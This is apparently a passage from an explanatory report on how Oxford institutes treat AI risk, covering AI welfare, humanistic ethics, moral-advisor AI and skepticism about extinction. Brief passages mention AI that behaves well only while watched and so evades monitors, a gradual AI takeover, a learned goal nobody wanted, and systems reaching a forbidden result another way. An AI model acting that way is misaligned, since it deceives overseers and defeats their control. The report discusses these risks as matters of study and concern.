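| US adults, 2023 | Is it wrong to torture sentient AI? | 76% agree |

GPI's researchers also studied when AI might become conscious. Caviola and Saad surveyed experts on how digital minds might arrive, and Noemi Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues compared the beliefs of AI researchers with those of the public. According to MINT Research, surveyed experts put the chance that conscious AI existed in 2025 at 4.5% or more, and the chance that it will exist by 2050 at 50%. Even 4.5% is above the 2% that Long and colleagues consider enough to justify precautions. The American public expected sentient AI much sooner, with a median forecast in 2023 of five years.

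These answers are a reason not to dismiss the possibility, but they are only weak evidence for it. The experts have no agreed test for consciousness and can't check their forecasts against a known case.

### Companies and governments

Anthropic has gone furthest towards what Long and colleagues asked for. It hired an AI welfare researcher in 2024, which Bradley and Saad believe no other major developer had done, and has since hired more. Google advertised for a scientist to study questions including machine consciousness.

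Outside researchers have begun to test models directly. MINT Research describes a 2025 experiment in which Tagliabue and Dung let Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 choose between topics. In 90% of sessions it started with its favourites, which included consciousness, and it still preferred them when they cost ten times as much. But its answers to a questionnaire about well-being changed when the researchers altered the prompts. Training could produce steady choices in a system that feels nothing, so the model's preferences don't show that it enjoyed anything, and its changing answers suggest that researchers can't learn much about its well-being by asking it.

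In 2025, Long, Sebo and a colleague reviewed the standard safety methods and found none that clearly avoided concerns about AI welfare. They called the conflict between safety and welfare "moderately strong". Other scholars think legal rights for AI would make it safer for people. If they are right, the two aims would partly coincide.

Governments have done little. The statement from the 2025 AI summit in Paris doesn't deal with digital minds, and some American states have banned legal personhood for AI in advance. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson opposes such personhood on the practical ground that a company could blame its AI for harm and escape liability. A company that sells AI labour has a reason to deny that its systems have interests, so Long and colleagues want companies to consult outside experts and the public. They expect that independent auditors and regulators may soon have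 to oversee the companies.

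## What does the Institute for Ethics in AI say about catastrophic risk?

The Institute for Ethics in AI does not appear to have an official position on catastrophic risk, and its members express their own views. John Tasioulas, the founding director, called the fear of human extinction far-fetched. His successor, Edward Harcourt, is more interested in what AI reveals about people. But the Institute has given a fellowship to Stuart Russell, a computer scientist well known for warning that people could lose control of AI.

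Like GPI, the Institute has no official position on AI catastrophe. GPI's philosophers debated the question in many papers, but few people at the Institute work on it.

### Staff and programmes

The Institute began with Schwarzman's gift, which the University announced in 2019. Tasioulas and the first academic team were appointed in September 2020, according to OxTalks, the University's events listing. The University of Oxford's *John Tasioulas* describes him as a moral and legal philosopher who came from King's College London.

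Tasioulas resigned in September 2025, five months after the University began investigating harassment allegations against him, according to *Questions about Sexual Harassment at Oxford* (2025), a summary of a Bloomberg report that gave neither the specific allegations nor the University's findings. He denies the allegations and says he will take legal action (Leiter Reports, *Sexual harassment at Oxford (a continuing saga, alas)*, 2025). The University said it could not comment on individual cases (Cherwell, *Bloomberg investigation sparks scrutiny over Oxford’s handling of sexual misconduct*, 2025). Harcourt, an Oxford philosopher of ethics and mind, then became interim director for 12 months (Institute for Ethics in AI, *Professor Edward Harcourt MBE appointed Director*).

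The Institute has since moved into the Stephen A. Schwarzman Centre for the Humanities. Schwarzman's gifts to Oxford, totalling £185 million, made the whole centre possible, so they don't show how much the Institute has to spend. In August 2026 the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Institute team* listed 16 academic staff, eight graduate scholars and nine administrators. Some of the academics share their time with other parts of Oxford, such as the Faculty of Law. They study privacy, trust, criminal justice, the regulation of AI, children's use of technology, and the effects of AI on work and care.

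The Accelerator Fellowship Programme brings in people from outside the University to work on practical projects. By October 2026 it listed 15 past and present fellows. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, works on digital democracy, and the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini works on bias in AI systems. Kit Green, a performer, explores the ethics of AI in therapy and the care of old people.

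The Institute also contains the Human-Centered AI Lab, which Ough took to be FHI's replacement. The lab's director, Philipp Koralus, studies reason and agency and wants to bring philosophy into the technology industry. His chair is named after Brendan McCord, an AI entrepreneur who founded the Cosmos Institute, which links philosophy with technology. *From Philosophy to Code* (McCord and Green, 2025) discusses what the humanities can offer in an age of AI.

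When the Institute for Ethics in AI announced its move, it said its central question was what it means to be human in the era of AI, and how to build the answer into code and practice. That question allows for research on catastrophic risk but doesn't require it.

### Tasioulas's case against optimising

In *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics* (2022), Tasioulas criticizes the view that the right action is whatever best satisfies people's preferences overall, which he considers the default ethics of AI scientists. His main example is Russell's book *Human Compatible*, which warns that AI could escape human control. Tasioulas objects that maximizing preference satisfaction could justify feeding Christians to lions if enough Romans enjoyed watching. He adds that preferences can come from prejudice, false information or long experience of oppression, so we have to ask which preferences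 people ought to have.

He calls his alternative humanistic ethics. It starts from the idea that there are many values, such as friendship, understanding, justice and mercy, and none is the master value. Human rights can't be the master value either, because nobody has a right to mercy and because AI can damage the environment in ways that matter apart from their effects on people. Some choices also have no best answer. Teaching might suit someone better than surgery, but several careers may still be equally eligible.

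In humanistic ethics, how a decision is made also matters. A cancer patient wants the most accurate diagnosis and may not care whether a machine made it. A criminal defendant has more to lose from a robot judge, even one less biased than a human, because the machine isn't a fellow citizen and can't take responsibility for the sentence.

Finally, Tasioulas thinks that taking part matters in itself. He thinks a good life consists of succeeding at worthwhile things, so a government couldn't give people good lives just by making them happy with a drug in the water supply. He values democracy partly for the same reason. In *To the shoemakers and the ship-builders* (2025), he restates the three ideas and complains that governments let economic growth crowd out values that markets don't capture.

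If Tasioulas is right that there may often be no single scale for comparing options, strong longtermism has a serious problem, because Greaves and MacAskill ask people to choose something close to the best option. He also suspects that effective altruism treats ethics as a guide for individuals and neglects institutions, which he thinks makes it conservative in effect. That criticism fits FHI's AI governance team poorly, since the team studied institutions and laws.

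But humanistic ethics gives no reason to ignore extinction. Extinction would end friendship, justice and democracy, so someone who believes in many values has many reasons to prevent it. Tasioulas can still deny that preventing it overrides everything else. A government that agreed with him could spend heavily on AI safety if it gave citizens a say and didn't sacrifice people's rights to do so.

His point about careers also has a use in AI safety, where Thornley bases his proposal for AI that accepts shutdown on the same kind of incomplete preference. An objection to optimising can therefore be useful whether or not one fears catastrophe.

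### Is extinction the wrong worry?

Ober and Tasioulas (2024), in *AI Ethics with Aristotle*, apply these ideas to regulation. Josiah Ober is a historian of ancient Greek democracy at Stanford. They call "safety" and "existential risk" unduly restrictive headings for regulating AI, and describe the worry about extinction in a robot apocalypse as "rather far-fetched". They think the deeper challenge is whether people can still live fulfilling lives when machines can do more and more of what people do. Ober and Tasioulas made the same argument on the Institute's blog. The Institute supported the work, but both pieces express their own views, not Institute policy.

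Ober and Tasioulas would worry even if researchers solved alignment. They would see a serious loss if safe, obedient machines replaced most workers, even if the state paid everyone a comfortable income and nothing had gone wrong by the standards of FHI's safety researchers. Ober and Tasioulas doubt that games could make up for the loss. The point of golf is to put a ball in a hole, which doesn't matter much, whereas a nurse's achievement includes the good it does for the patient.

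That argument is a good reason to add a second concern, but not to dismiss the first. Tasioulas had explained in 2022 why he set aside AI with the full range of human abilities. He doubted that it would arrive in the foreseeable future, and thought that discussing it distracted people from existing AI. He also objected to calling a machine intelligent if it would wipe out humanity to make paperclips.

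The doubt about timing was easier to defend in 2022, before companies sold AI agents as ordinary products. The argument about power-seeking also doesn't require a machine that matches people at everything, since many less capable systems might gain power together. The paperclip machine would be just as dangerous if we refused to call it intelligent. The complaint about distraction is stronger, because regulators can spend too much time even on a real danger.

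Parts of the Aristotelian view support the people it is meant to answer. Ober and Tasioulas hold that human morality grows out of human nature, so a being with a different nature would probably not be attuned to it. Their example is the Greek gods, who often behave monstrously by human standards. They use this to argue against trying to build AI with general human abilities. But if a company builds it anyway, their premise is a reason to fear the result. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis gives a similar reason for fear without relying on a theory of human nature.

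They advise treating AI as a set of intelligent tools and never as colleagues, friends or fellow citizens. Aristotle defended slavery by claiming that some people were slaves by nature, and they take his error as a warning against making beings with minds like ours and then using them. Bales reached a related conclusion about willing servants. Drexler gave similar advice at FHI as a way to avoid the dangers of AI agents.

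The practical proposals also overlap with AI safety. Ober and Tasioulas propose a limited human right to a human decision, which would bar AI from making some decisions and let people opt out of or appeal others. If this right covered military command and high political office, it would also hinder the gradual AI takeover that Bales describes.

Ober and Tasioulas would also use AI to let far more people govern. In ancient Athens, a council of 500 citizens, drawn by lot from 139 districts, set the agenda for an assembly that 6,000 to 8,000 people attended. They suggest that AI could select a modern council's members at random and brief them. In a larger assembly, it could give every citizen the same information in a form that suited them, circulate rival proposals, and measure how many people supported each and how strongly.

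An assembly like this could decide how much risk from AI a country should accept, a choice that companies now largely make. But its members would depend on AI for their facts about AI. Ober and Tasioulas want responsible people to monitor the system, but that would be hard if the system behaved well only while it was being watched.

### Harcourt on what is special about people

Harcourt argues that thinking about machines also invites us to think about ourselves, according to *What AI is asking us about ourselves*, a 2026 University of Oxford profile. He gives an example in *The human factor*, a pair of short essays by him and the artist Refik Anadol. Jack is having an affair. His wife, Jill, knows about it, Jack knows that she knows, and she knows that too. Jack has no relevant information left to give her, yet he still hasn't told her. Harcourt suggests that telling may be less like transferring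 information than like shaking hands, in which case perhaps only people can do it.

He thinks people may be irreplaceable in psychotherapy, companionship and childcare if human relationships need flesh and blood. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *AI and humanity*, which describes the research area he works in, raises similar doubts about whether a machine could really commiserate or apologise. It treats the arrival of AI "welfare experts" as a sign that some people think human intelligence can be recreated elsewhere. But Long and colleagues' argument doesn't require a machine that can apologise, since a dog can suffer without being able to apologise.

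Human uniqueness would not make AI safe, because a machine can displace people without being like them. Harcourt makes this point himself with the spinning jenny, which put a generation of yarn spinners out of work even though no one thought it was conscious.

Harcourt is also wary of blaming AI. In *Ethics-washing and Us-washing* (2026), he describes a notice taped to a till at a railway station, telling staff to smile when they gave change. He argues that if we order workers to smile, we shouldn't be surprised that we build chatbots that ask how you are feeling. Where AI is bad, he writes, "its badness is our badness", and consumers share the blame with producers. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026) put more pressure on companies. In *AI’s existential crisis*, they argue that the public should demand more than promises of growth from firms that warn about their own technology.

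Harcourt's explanation fits the commercial race to release AI and deliberate misuse. It is less helpful with a system that learns a goal nobody wanted, like the boat-racing program, because that behaviour doesn't reflect a human vice. People would still be responsible for releasing such a system, but to prevent the failure they would have to understand both themselves and the training.

Harcourt's essay *Beyond Regulation* raises a harder problem for anyone planning the far future. He expects AI to change what people value, perhaps including how much they care about privacy, as railways did. When railways were proposed to a king of Prussia, the king asked why it mattered whether people reached Potsdam a few hours earlier or later, but once the railways were built, people came to want speed. Much of today's AI ethics is therefore an attempt to influence future values, and can't just apply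 a fixed standard.

MacAskill also thinks AI could determine which values survive, and wants people to prepare for that. If Harcourt is right that we can't yet know how our values will change, it is hard to say now which future would be very good. Harcourt's argument weakens the case for preventing extinction much less, because if humanity dies out, no one will be left to develop better values.

### Where catastrophic risk comes in

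On 27 February 2025, Russell spoke at an Institute colloquium called "Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence". According to OxTalks, the hosts were the philosopher Ruth Chang and Tasioulas, who had criticised Russell's ethical views in print three years earlier. Russell favours AI that is uncertain about what people want. Tasioulas objects that if such an AI learned people's existing preferences and satisfied them perfectly, it would satisfy the prejudiced ones too. Someone can accept that objection and still agree with Russell that an AI should let people correct it.

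Russell has since become a senior fellow of the accelerator programme. He is the only one of its 15 fellows whose main subject is the control of advanced AI. He also leads the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, whose name combines safety and ethics, two concerns that people often treat as rivals.

Several members work on questions that the argument about catastrophe raises, without necessarily working on catastrophe:

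- David Storrs-Fox studies groups made up of people and AI agents, including what such groups can do and whether they can bear moral responsibility. This would matter if AI came to run parts of a government or an army alongside people.
- Emma Curran studies how to weigh and distribute risks, and what we owe to people in the far future, both of which matter to the dispute over strong longtermism.
- Raphaël Millière investigates what AI systems can and can't do, and Theodor Nenu works on the ethical and theoretical questions that artificial minds raise.

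Thorstad was a visiting fellow at the Institute in Trinity (summer) term 2026, which brought him back to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy the year after GPI closed.

Human rights are a larger part of the Institute's work. It held its first summit on AI and human rights on 5 October 2026, and the next day the United Nations Human Rights Council adopted Resolution 63/15 without a vote. Yuval Shany, an international lawyer in the accelerator programme, calls it the council's first detailed resolution devoted only to AI and human rights. In *Towards a global AI human rights law*, on the Institute's blog, he welcomes the resolution but thinks it falls short in several ways.

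Shany lists the rights that the resolution treats as at risk from AI, including privacy, free expression, equal treatment, decent working conditions, participation in public affairs, and freedom from violence and harm. Neither human extinction nor loss of control over AI is on the list. The resolution does call for meaningful human oversight and for assessments of AI's effects on human rights, which could help prevent both.

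Human rights law could in principle go further, since a catastrophe that killed billions would violate their right to life. Like Shulman and Thornley's argument, an argument based on this right could rest entirely on people who are already alive. It would also avoid putting a price on each life, which Tasioulas would probably see as an advantage.

### Is the Institute a successor to FHI?

Some of FHI's admirers say it isn't. A selection of the Institute's events and members' publications from 2025 and 2026 mostly supports them.

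| Date | Event or publication | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Colloquium with Russell | Making advanced AI beneficial |
| March 2025 | Summit with 150 participants, then a white paper | AI in social care |
| May 2025 | Workshop at Westminster | Copyright and creative work |
| 2025 | Journal article by Thomas Mitchell | Trust and transparency in AI |
| 2025 | Journal article by Storrs-Fox | Ability and moral responsibility |
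| March 2026 | Article by Harcourt | Human responsibility for AI's faults |
| October 2026 | Summit at Rhodes House | AI and human rights |
| October 2026 | Article by Shany | The UN resolution |

Only Russell's colloquium was mainly about the kind of danger that FHI studied. Unlike FHI, the Institute has no teams working on technical alignment or biological risks. It studies regulation, but mostly of AI that people already use.

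The Institute also chooses its questions differently from FHI, which preferred neglected subjects. The Institute works on copyright and social care, which already have governments' attention, and Britain's social care minister spoke at the March summit. It can therefore offer ministers research they can use immediately, while FHI often worked on problems years before any ministry wanted an answer.

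Some of FHI's admirers say that the Institute has produced no ideas as important as FHI's. A list of topics isn't enough to judge that claim. People who think extinction is the most important problem will find less of use in a paper on trust, however good it is.

The Institute has more in common with GPI than with FHI. It works in an ordinary academic style, and Curran and Thorstad both write about how much the far future should count. That question was central to GPI, but at the Institute it is the interest of one lecturer and a visitor. The University's prediction that FHI's work would continue elsewhere in Oxford fits the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative better than the Institute.

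## What does the Uehiro Oxford Institute contribute on AI?

The Uehiro Oxford Institute works mainly on how people should use AI in medicine, in moral decisions and to predict behaviour. Some of its philosophers have also written about human extinction, but its work from 2025 and 2026 contains almost nothing on catastrophic AI risk.

### From centre to institute

The Uehiro Foundation on Ethics and Education, based in Japan, set up a chair in practical ethics at Oxford in 2002. The Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics opened a year later under Julian Savulescu, the first holder of the chair, and FHI grew up beside it. Eiji Uehiro, who created the foundation in 1987, took his interest in moral education from his father's survival of the bombing of Hiroshima, according to Cherwell's *New Oxford ethics institute aims to answer ‘how should we live?’*

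The centre belonged to the Faculty of Philosophy until October 2024, when it became an institute of the Humanities Division through a gift from the foundation. The stated reason was that practical ethics depends on many disciplines. Roger Crisp, the moral philosopher who became its director, told Cherwell that the institute would need specialists in politics, science and medicine. The gift also pays for research fellowships and graduate scholarships.

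Crisp led the centre and then the institute for about three years. Thomas Douglas, a philosopher who first trained as a doctor, became interim director on 1 October 2026, according to the University of Oxford Humanities Division's *New Interim Director for Uehiro Oxford Institute*. Crisp stays on as a senior research fellow. Applications for the permanent post closed on 2 September, but the University does not appear to have named anyone yet.

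### Starting from a decision

Practical ethics usually starts from a decision somebody has to make. The philosopher finds out how the practice works, identifies the moral principles at stake, tests them against cases and objections, and makes a recommendation.

A good example is an online tool for museum trustees who are considering whether to return a cultural object. It takes them through a set of questions drawn from existing guidance and research, and helps them record how they reached their conclusion. Jonathan Pugh led the project with help from lawyers, museum staff and other philosophers, according to the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Annual report 2025-26* (2026).

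GPI began by asking which problems matter most. The Uehiro Institute more often tries to help with a problem that a profession already has. This approach works well when there is an established practice and a person in charge, but it is harder to apply to an AI catastrophe, which has no precedent and which no single person is responsible for preventing.

### Stronger weapons and the same morals

The centre's best-known work on existential risk is *Unfit for the Future* (2012), by Savulescu and the Swedish philosopher Ingmar Persson, who still advises the Institute. They argue that human morality evolved in small groups with simple tools. People care most about those close to them and about the near future, their sympathy hardly grows with the number of victims, and they feel much more responsible for harm they cause than for harm they fail to prevent.

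These habits did less damage when nobody could do much harm. Persson and Savulescu point out that it has always been easier to harm people than to help them. Almost any driver could kill several people today, but few will get the chance to save as many. Technology widens this gap to the point where a small group could cause what they call "ultimate harm", which would make worthwhile life on Earth impossible for ever.

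Some invented numbers show why they worry about the spread of knowledge. Suppose one person in a million is willing to cause ultimate harm and one in a million is able to. If willingness and ability are unrelated, a world of eight billion people will probably contain nobody with both. If the ability spreads to one person in a thousand, about eight people will have both.

Persson and Savulescu conclude that making people cleverer without making them morally better could be disastrous. They want research into moral enhancement, meaning the improvement of people's moral motives through education and, if safe methods can be found, drugs or genetic changes. The philosopher John Harris objects that this would take away the freedom to do wrong, without which doing right has little value.

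In a 2012 paper, Persson and Savulescu described a thought experiment about AI. A computer called the God Machine monitors everyone's thoughts and intervenes only when someone is about to do something terrible, by changing that person's intention. People remain free in every other respect. Persson and Savulescu think that preventing such acts could justify losing the freedom to commit murder.

A more practical difficulty is that moral enhancement would have to reach the few people who want to cause a catastrophe, and they are the least likely to volunteer. The God Machine would reach everyone, but it would itself be dangerous, as would a superintelligence built to prevent every catastrophe. Better human motives also wouldn't stop a system from learning a goal that nobody wanted, a limit the book shares with Harcourt's essay on AI's faults.

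### A machine that gives moral advice

AI might improve people's decisions without altering their brains. *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence* (Giubilini and Savulescu 2017) starts with a person who wants to recycle an empty cup but doesn't know what it is made of or where the contents of each bin end up, and has no time to find out. People often fall short of their own standards in this way, through missing information, bias or weakness of will. Alberto Giubilini was then at the Oxford Martin School and has since joined the Uehiro Institute.

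Their proposed adviser would learn a user's values by asking questions, gather the relevant facts, and rank the options by how well they fit those values. It could find a restaurant that meets the user's standards on animal welfare, or show a health minister which response to an epidemic best respects privacy.

The philosophical model for the artificial adviser is Roderick Firth's ideal observer, an imaginary being who knows all the non-moral facts, can hold them all in mind at once, and is impartial, unemotional and consistent. Firth used it to explain what moral statements mean. The artificial adviser is also impartial, unemotional and consistent, but it has no moral standpoint of its own, so its advice always has the form "if these are your principles, you ought to do this".

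A murderer could misuse such advice. Giubilini and Savulescu therefore want a panel of moral experts to add basic filters that stop the adviser from ever recommending acts such as killing or stealing. They accept that the filters will occasionally rule out the right answer, such as killing an attacker to save many people, but think these cases are rare.

They regard unwelcome advice as a benefit. A user who claims to be a strict utilitarian might hear that they should give half their income to charity. The user could then give more than before, settle for giving a third, or decide that they aren't a utilitarian. Philosophers call this process reaching reflective equilibrium, which means adjusting principles and judgements until they fit together.

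Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Moral Advisors*, object that people don't have a stable set of values to enter. Someone's judgement of the same act can change with the wording of the question, recent events and their situation. A person is never free of these influences when telling the machine what they value. Liu and colleagues add that principles conflict daily. For instance, a filter against racial discrimination could clash with a user's wish to support minority-owned businesses.

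This is a serious objection to the 2017 design, which used a fixed list of principles. Giubilini, Savulescu and others replied in 2024 with a version that could follow changes in the user's values, because it used a language model trained on what the user had written over the years. But a record of what somebody has written doesn't show which changes were improvements. A person who had gradually become crueller would get crueller advice, as far as the filters allowed.

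Another danger is that people will stop thinking for themselves. In *Rage against the authority machines*, Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024) compare two ways of learning that it is raining. A friend can tell you, or can point to the window and let you look. If an adviser only tells people what to do, they may act well while they have it but be no better, or even worse, at moral reasoning once it is gone. Landes and colleagues favour an adviser that asks questions, as Socrates did, and lets users reach their own conclusions. Cristina Voinea works at the Uehiro Institute.

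Their design protects users' skills better but loses much of the original's appeal, since the person with the empty cup wanted to know which bin to use. It may be best to have the machine look up facts and leave the moral reasoning to users, although choosing which facts to mention is partly a moral decision.

### Who gets the credit?

In 2023, Sebastian Porsdam Mann, Brian Earp, Savulescu and others argued that chatbots create an asymmetry between credit and blame. A doctor who spends ten seconds getting a chatbot to write a leaflet for patients deserves little praise if the leaflet is excellent, because it took hardly any skill or effort. But the doctor deserves blame for not checking it if it contains a dangerous mistake.

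*Credit and blame for AI-generated content* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 1,802 people in the United States, Britain, China and Singapore. Participants judged how much credit or blame someone deserved for producing something helpful or harmful with an ordinary language model, with a model personalised on that person's own earlier writing, or with no AI.

People generally gave more credit to users of the personalised model, perhaps because the earlier writing had taken work. Personalisation did not significantly affect blame, with a partial exception in China. British participants assigned more blame for harmful writing when the writer had used either kind of AI.

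The survey shows what people believe about credit, not who deserves it. Its results are still useful to a university or journal writing rules on AI, since people are unlikely to follow rules that seem unfair to them. The results may not apply to AI agents, whose users sometimes specify only a goal and never see most of the work.

The paper also shows how international this research is. Its seven authors have affiliations in Oxford, Singapore, Copenhagen, Granada and Hangzhou. Neither Earp nor Porsdam Mann is on the Institute's staff list for 2025–26, and Savulescu works there only a fifth of the time.

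### Asking the data what a patient would want

When a patient is unconscious, doctors often ask a relative what the patient would have chosen. Relatives find this distressing and are often wrong. A 2006 review by David Shalowitz and colleagues found that such surrogates predicted patients' wishes correctly only 68% of the time.

Other researchers had proposed an algorithm that would predict a patient's wishes from the known preferences of people of similar age, sex and background. Critics replied that this ignores the patient as an individual. A Catholic woman of 80 may not want what most Catholic women of 80 want, or may want it for different reasons.

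In 2024 Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, including Savulescu and the Institute's deputy director, Dominic Wilkinson, suggested training a language model on the patient's own data instead. With the patient's permission, it could use earlier treatment decisions, emails or social media posts. They argue that such a predictor would respect autonomy better because it would reflect the patient's own values. They supported the proposal with research on what language models can do but did not test it on patients.

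The main objection is that even if a model correctly predicts that you would agree to an operation, you haven't agreed to it. This matters less for an unconscious patient, who can't decide anything, but somebody must still judge whether the prediction is reliable and whether the circumstances have changed. J. J. Cordeiro and M. Kirjanenko argued in a 2025 article that human surrogates therefore remain necessary. They published it as students on the Institute's master's course, where AI ethics and data ethics are the most popular modules.

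The objection from unstable values also applies here. Healthy people often say they would hate to live with a disability but adapt if they become disabled, so a model trained on what they wrote while healthy could confidently predict a refusal they would later have regretted. A relative could make the same mistake, but a doctor may find it easier to question a relative than a machine. Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp have since extended the discussion to children, many of whom have no settled values to predict.

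### Predicting crime

Courts and prisons use risk scores to help decide whom to detain, release or treat. In 2017 Douglas, Pugh, Savulescu and two co-authors argued that the evidence on how well these tools work was too poor to justify the weight officials put on them. One of the co-authors, the psychiatrist Seena Fazel, had reviewed studies of almost 25,000 people and found that only 41% of those judged likely to commit violence went on to do so. If a court detained everyone in that group, most of the people it locked up would not have been violent.

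Benjamin Davies and Douglas later examined a problem specific to machine learning. Designers often try to prevent racial discrimination by leaving race out of the data. But if race is correlated with recorded reoffending, the system may find a combination of other facts, such as address, income and school, that identifies race perfectly, in which case removing race changes nothing. Davies and Douglas argue that on some accounts of why discrimination is wrong, using such a proxy could be as bad as using race openly.

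A critic could reply that the system should be judged by how many people it treats unfairly, which depends more on its errors than on its method. On that view, including race might even be right if it made the scores more accurate for everyone. Douglas and his colleagues had themselves warned in 2017 against removing contentious variables too hastily.

The hidden proxy is a small example of a problem that also worries alignment researchers, in which developers forbid something and the system produces the same result another way. The Institute studies this as a problem of justice in sentencing, where the harm is already happening. Douglas also helps direct an Oxford Martin School programme on alternatives to prison, which has almost £1 million for 2025 to 2028. One of its aims is to improve the tools used in sentencing.

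### Would extinction be bad?

In a 2021 article for the *New Statesman*, before he became director, Crisp questioned the assumption, shared by most people who worry about AI catastrophe, that human extinction would be terrible. He suggested that some suffering may be so bad that no amount of happiness could make up for it. If so, a future with trillions of happy people and a few in agony might be worse than no future at all. Crisp claimed only that extinction might be good, and that philosophers should give the question much more attention.

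Crisp's argument threatens strong longtermism more than Thorstad's objections do. Thorstad argues that the future is less valuable than longtermists think, but Crisp raises the possibility that its value is negative. If it is, the enormous number of future lives that Greaves and MacAskill estimate would be a reason against saving humanity.

Even so, someone who shares Crisp's doubts has reasons to prevent an AI catastrophe. It could kill billions of people who want to live, and it might leave behind a world of suffering animals or digital minds. Extinction is also irreversible. If humanity survives, it could keep studying the question and might learn to prevent the worst suffering.

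### The work of 2025 and 2026

The Uehiro Oxford Institute's *AI and Digital Ethics* lists its research in this area. Eight of the papers are from 2025 or 2026.

| Subject | Papers |
|---|---|
| Language models and informed consent | 4 |
| When to introduce opaque AI systems into healthcare | 1 |
| Predicting what child patients would want | 1 |
| Digital copies of people and longer lives | 1 |
| Privacy in relationships with AI | 1 |
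| Catastrophic AI risk | 0 |

Jemima Allen, who first came to Oxford as a visiting medical student from Monash University in Australia, is the lead author of five of the eight papers. Savulescu, Earp or both co-wrote seven. Much of the Institute's recent reputation in AI ethics therefore comes from the work of people based mainly elsewhere.

Its newer projects have a similar focus. Pugh is leading a three-year study of insurers that use AI and genetic tests to set individual prices, a practice that could be unfair to people with unlucky genes. Hazem Zohny has studied how medical chatbots should talk to patients. In November 2025, he and Crisp hosted a workshop with Akita International University in Japan. One question at the workshop was whether language models can reliably work towards reflective equilibrium, which an artificial moral adviser would have to help its users do.

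The annual report for 2025–26 doesn't mention catastrophic AI risk. The most closely related items are David Edmonds's *Death in a Shallow Pond*, a book on Peter Singer's argument for helping distant strangers and the effective altruism movement it inspired, and the Parfit Memorial Lecture, which the Institute took over from GPI. According to the report, the lecture takes place "biannually". If that means every two years, the next would be due in 2027, and the lack of a 2026 lecture doesn't suggest that the Institute has dropped it.

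## Why do Oxford Internet Institute scholars object to talk of existential risk?

Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute (OII) think that talk of human extinction draws attention away from harm AI is already doing. They have also called the danger far-fetched, and Wachter has dismissed one prominent warning as publicity. Luciano Floridi, a philosopher who led much of the institute's work on digital ethics before he left for Yale, thought the fear came from a mistake about what AI is. These objections need different evidence, though people often treat them as one. The claim that extinction is too unlikely to discuss has become harder to defend since 2023. Suspicion of the AI companies is easier to defend, but it helps more in deciding whom to trust than in deciding whether a claim is true.

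### Ethics in a social science department

The Oxford Internet Institute (OII) is a research and teaching department that has spent 25 years studying how new technology affects people. In October 2025 it announced that Scott Hale, who works on misinformation and collective action, would become director in January 2026 (Oxford Internet Institute, 2025). Directors typically serve for three years.

The staff's comments to journalists in July 2026 give a fair idea of the department's interests. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *How public opinion is turning against AI*, Chris Russell spoke about American companies' influence over medical decisions, Fabian Stephany about the threat to junior jobs, and Wachter about language models whose biases could sway public opinion.

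Floridi worked at the OII for about ten years before moving to Yale in 2023 to found its Digital Ethics Center. In a 2016 essay for the magazine Aeon, *Should We Be Afraid of AI?*, he described the argument over superintelligent machines as a quarrel between two churches. The "Singularitarians" believe that such machines are likely in the foreseeable future, that they could dominate humanity, and that people alive today have a duty to prevent this. The "AItheists" reply that computers only manipulate symbols and so can never think.

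Floridi rejected both. He accepted that a machine with real intelligence was logically possible, but thought it utterly implausible because nobody had any idea how to begin building one. He answered the deniers with Alan Turing's remark that the question of whether machines can think is too meaningless to deserve discussion. Machines can change people's lives without thinking. To automate dishwashing, engineers built a box in which a very simple machine could do the job, rather than a robot that scrubs plates at a sink as a person would. Floridi thought people were rearranging the world to suit AI in much the same way, and that we should worry about how humans design and use it.

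### From principles to legal duties

Floridi also chaired the scientific committee of a European group that proposed five principles for AI in 2018: do good, do no harm, respect people's autonomy, be just, and make systems explicable. The first four come from medical ethics.

By 2019 at least 84 initiatives had published AI ethics principles or similar statements, and they were converging on much the same list. In *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI*, published that year, Mittelstadt argued that this approach lacked the institutions that make principles work in medicine. Doctors and patients share an aim, the patient's health, while an AI developer works for a company that may gain from something its users don't want. Medicine also has a long professional history, tested ways of putting principles into practice, and regulators who can stop a bad doctor from practising. AI development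 had none of these to the same degree. Two companies could both endorse "fairness", mean different things by it, and face no penalty for ignoring it. Among other remedies, Mittelstadt suggested licensing the developers of high-risk systems.

He and Wachter have spent much of their careers trying to turn such principles into duties that courts could enforce. In 2018, they and Russell proposed that people affected by an automated decision should learn what would have changed it. A bank could tell a rejected applicant that an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000 would have secured the loan. The applicant then has something to contest or act on, and the bank doesn't have to reveal how its software works. In 2019, Wachter and Mittelstadt proposed a right to reasonable inferences. A company that wanted to make risky guesses about people, such as guessing their health from their shopping, would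 first have to show that the data was relevant and the method reliable.

Their best-known work on language models is about "careless speech". In *Do Large Language Models Have a Legal Duty to Tell the Truth?* (2024), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell define it as output that is plausible, helpful and confident but contains factual errors, misleading references or biased information. Suppose a student asks about a treaty and gets the right date, the right signatories and an invented quotation. Nobody lied to the student, because nobody intended to deceive. The mistake is also too small for most people to notice or sue over. But if millions of people get such answers every day, and some of the errors end up in essays, articles and later training data, society's shared knowledge becomes less reliable.

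The three found that European law imposes only limited duties to tell the truth, and only in particular sectors. They want companies that provide language models to have a general duty to reduce careless speech, and they want open, democratic processes for deciding how to make the models more truthful. Such a duty would be easy to apply to an invented quotation but much harder to apply to questions that experts dispute.

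The Oxford Internet Institute scholars who write about careless speech describe it as a long-term risk. They object to a particular story about the future, in which one powerful machine suddenly turns on humanity, not to thinking decades ahead. An AI expert quoted in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) similarly complained that people expect catastrophe to come from rogue AI and overlook "slow structural harms to society that accumulate".

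### Is extinction too unlikely to matter?

In May 2023 the Centre for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Senior figures at Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who had just left Google. In LBC's *Artificial intelligence warning over human extinction labelled ‘publicity stunt’* (2023), Wachter said the probability of extinction was "close to zero", given what we knew about the technology. She thought it might or might not happen "in a couple of hundred years", which was too far off for anyone to do anything useful about it.

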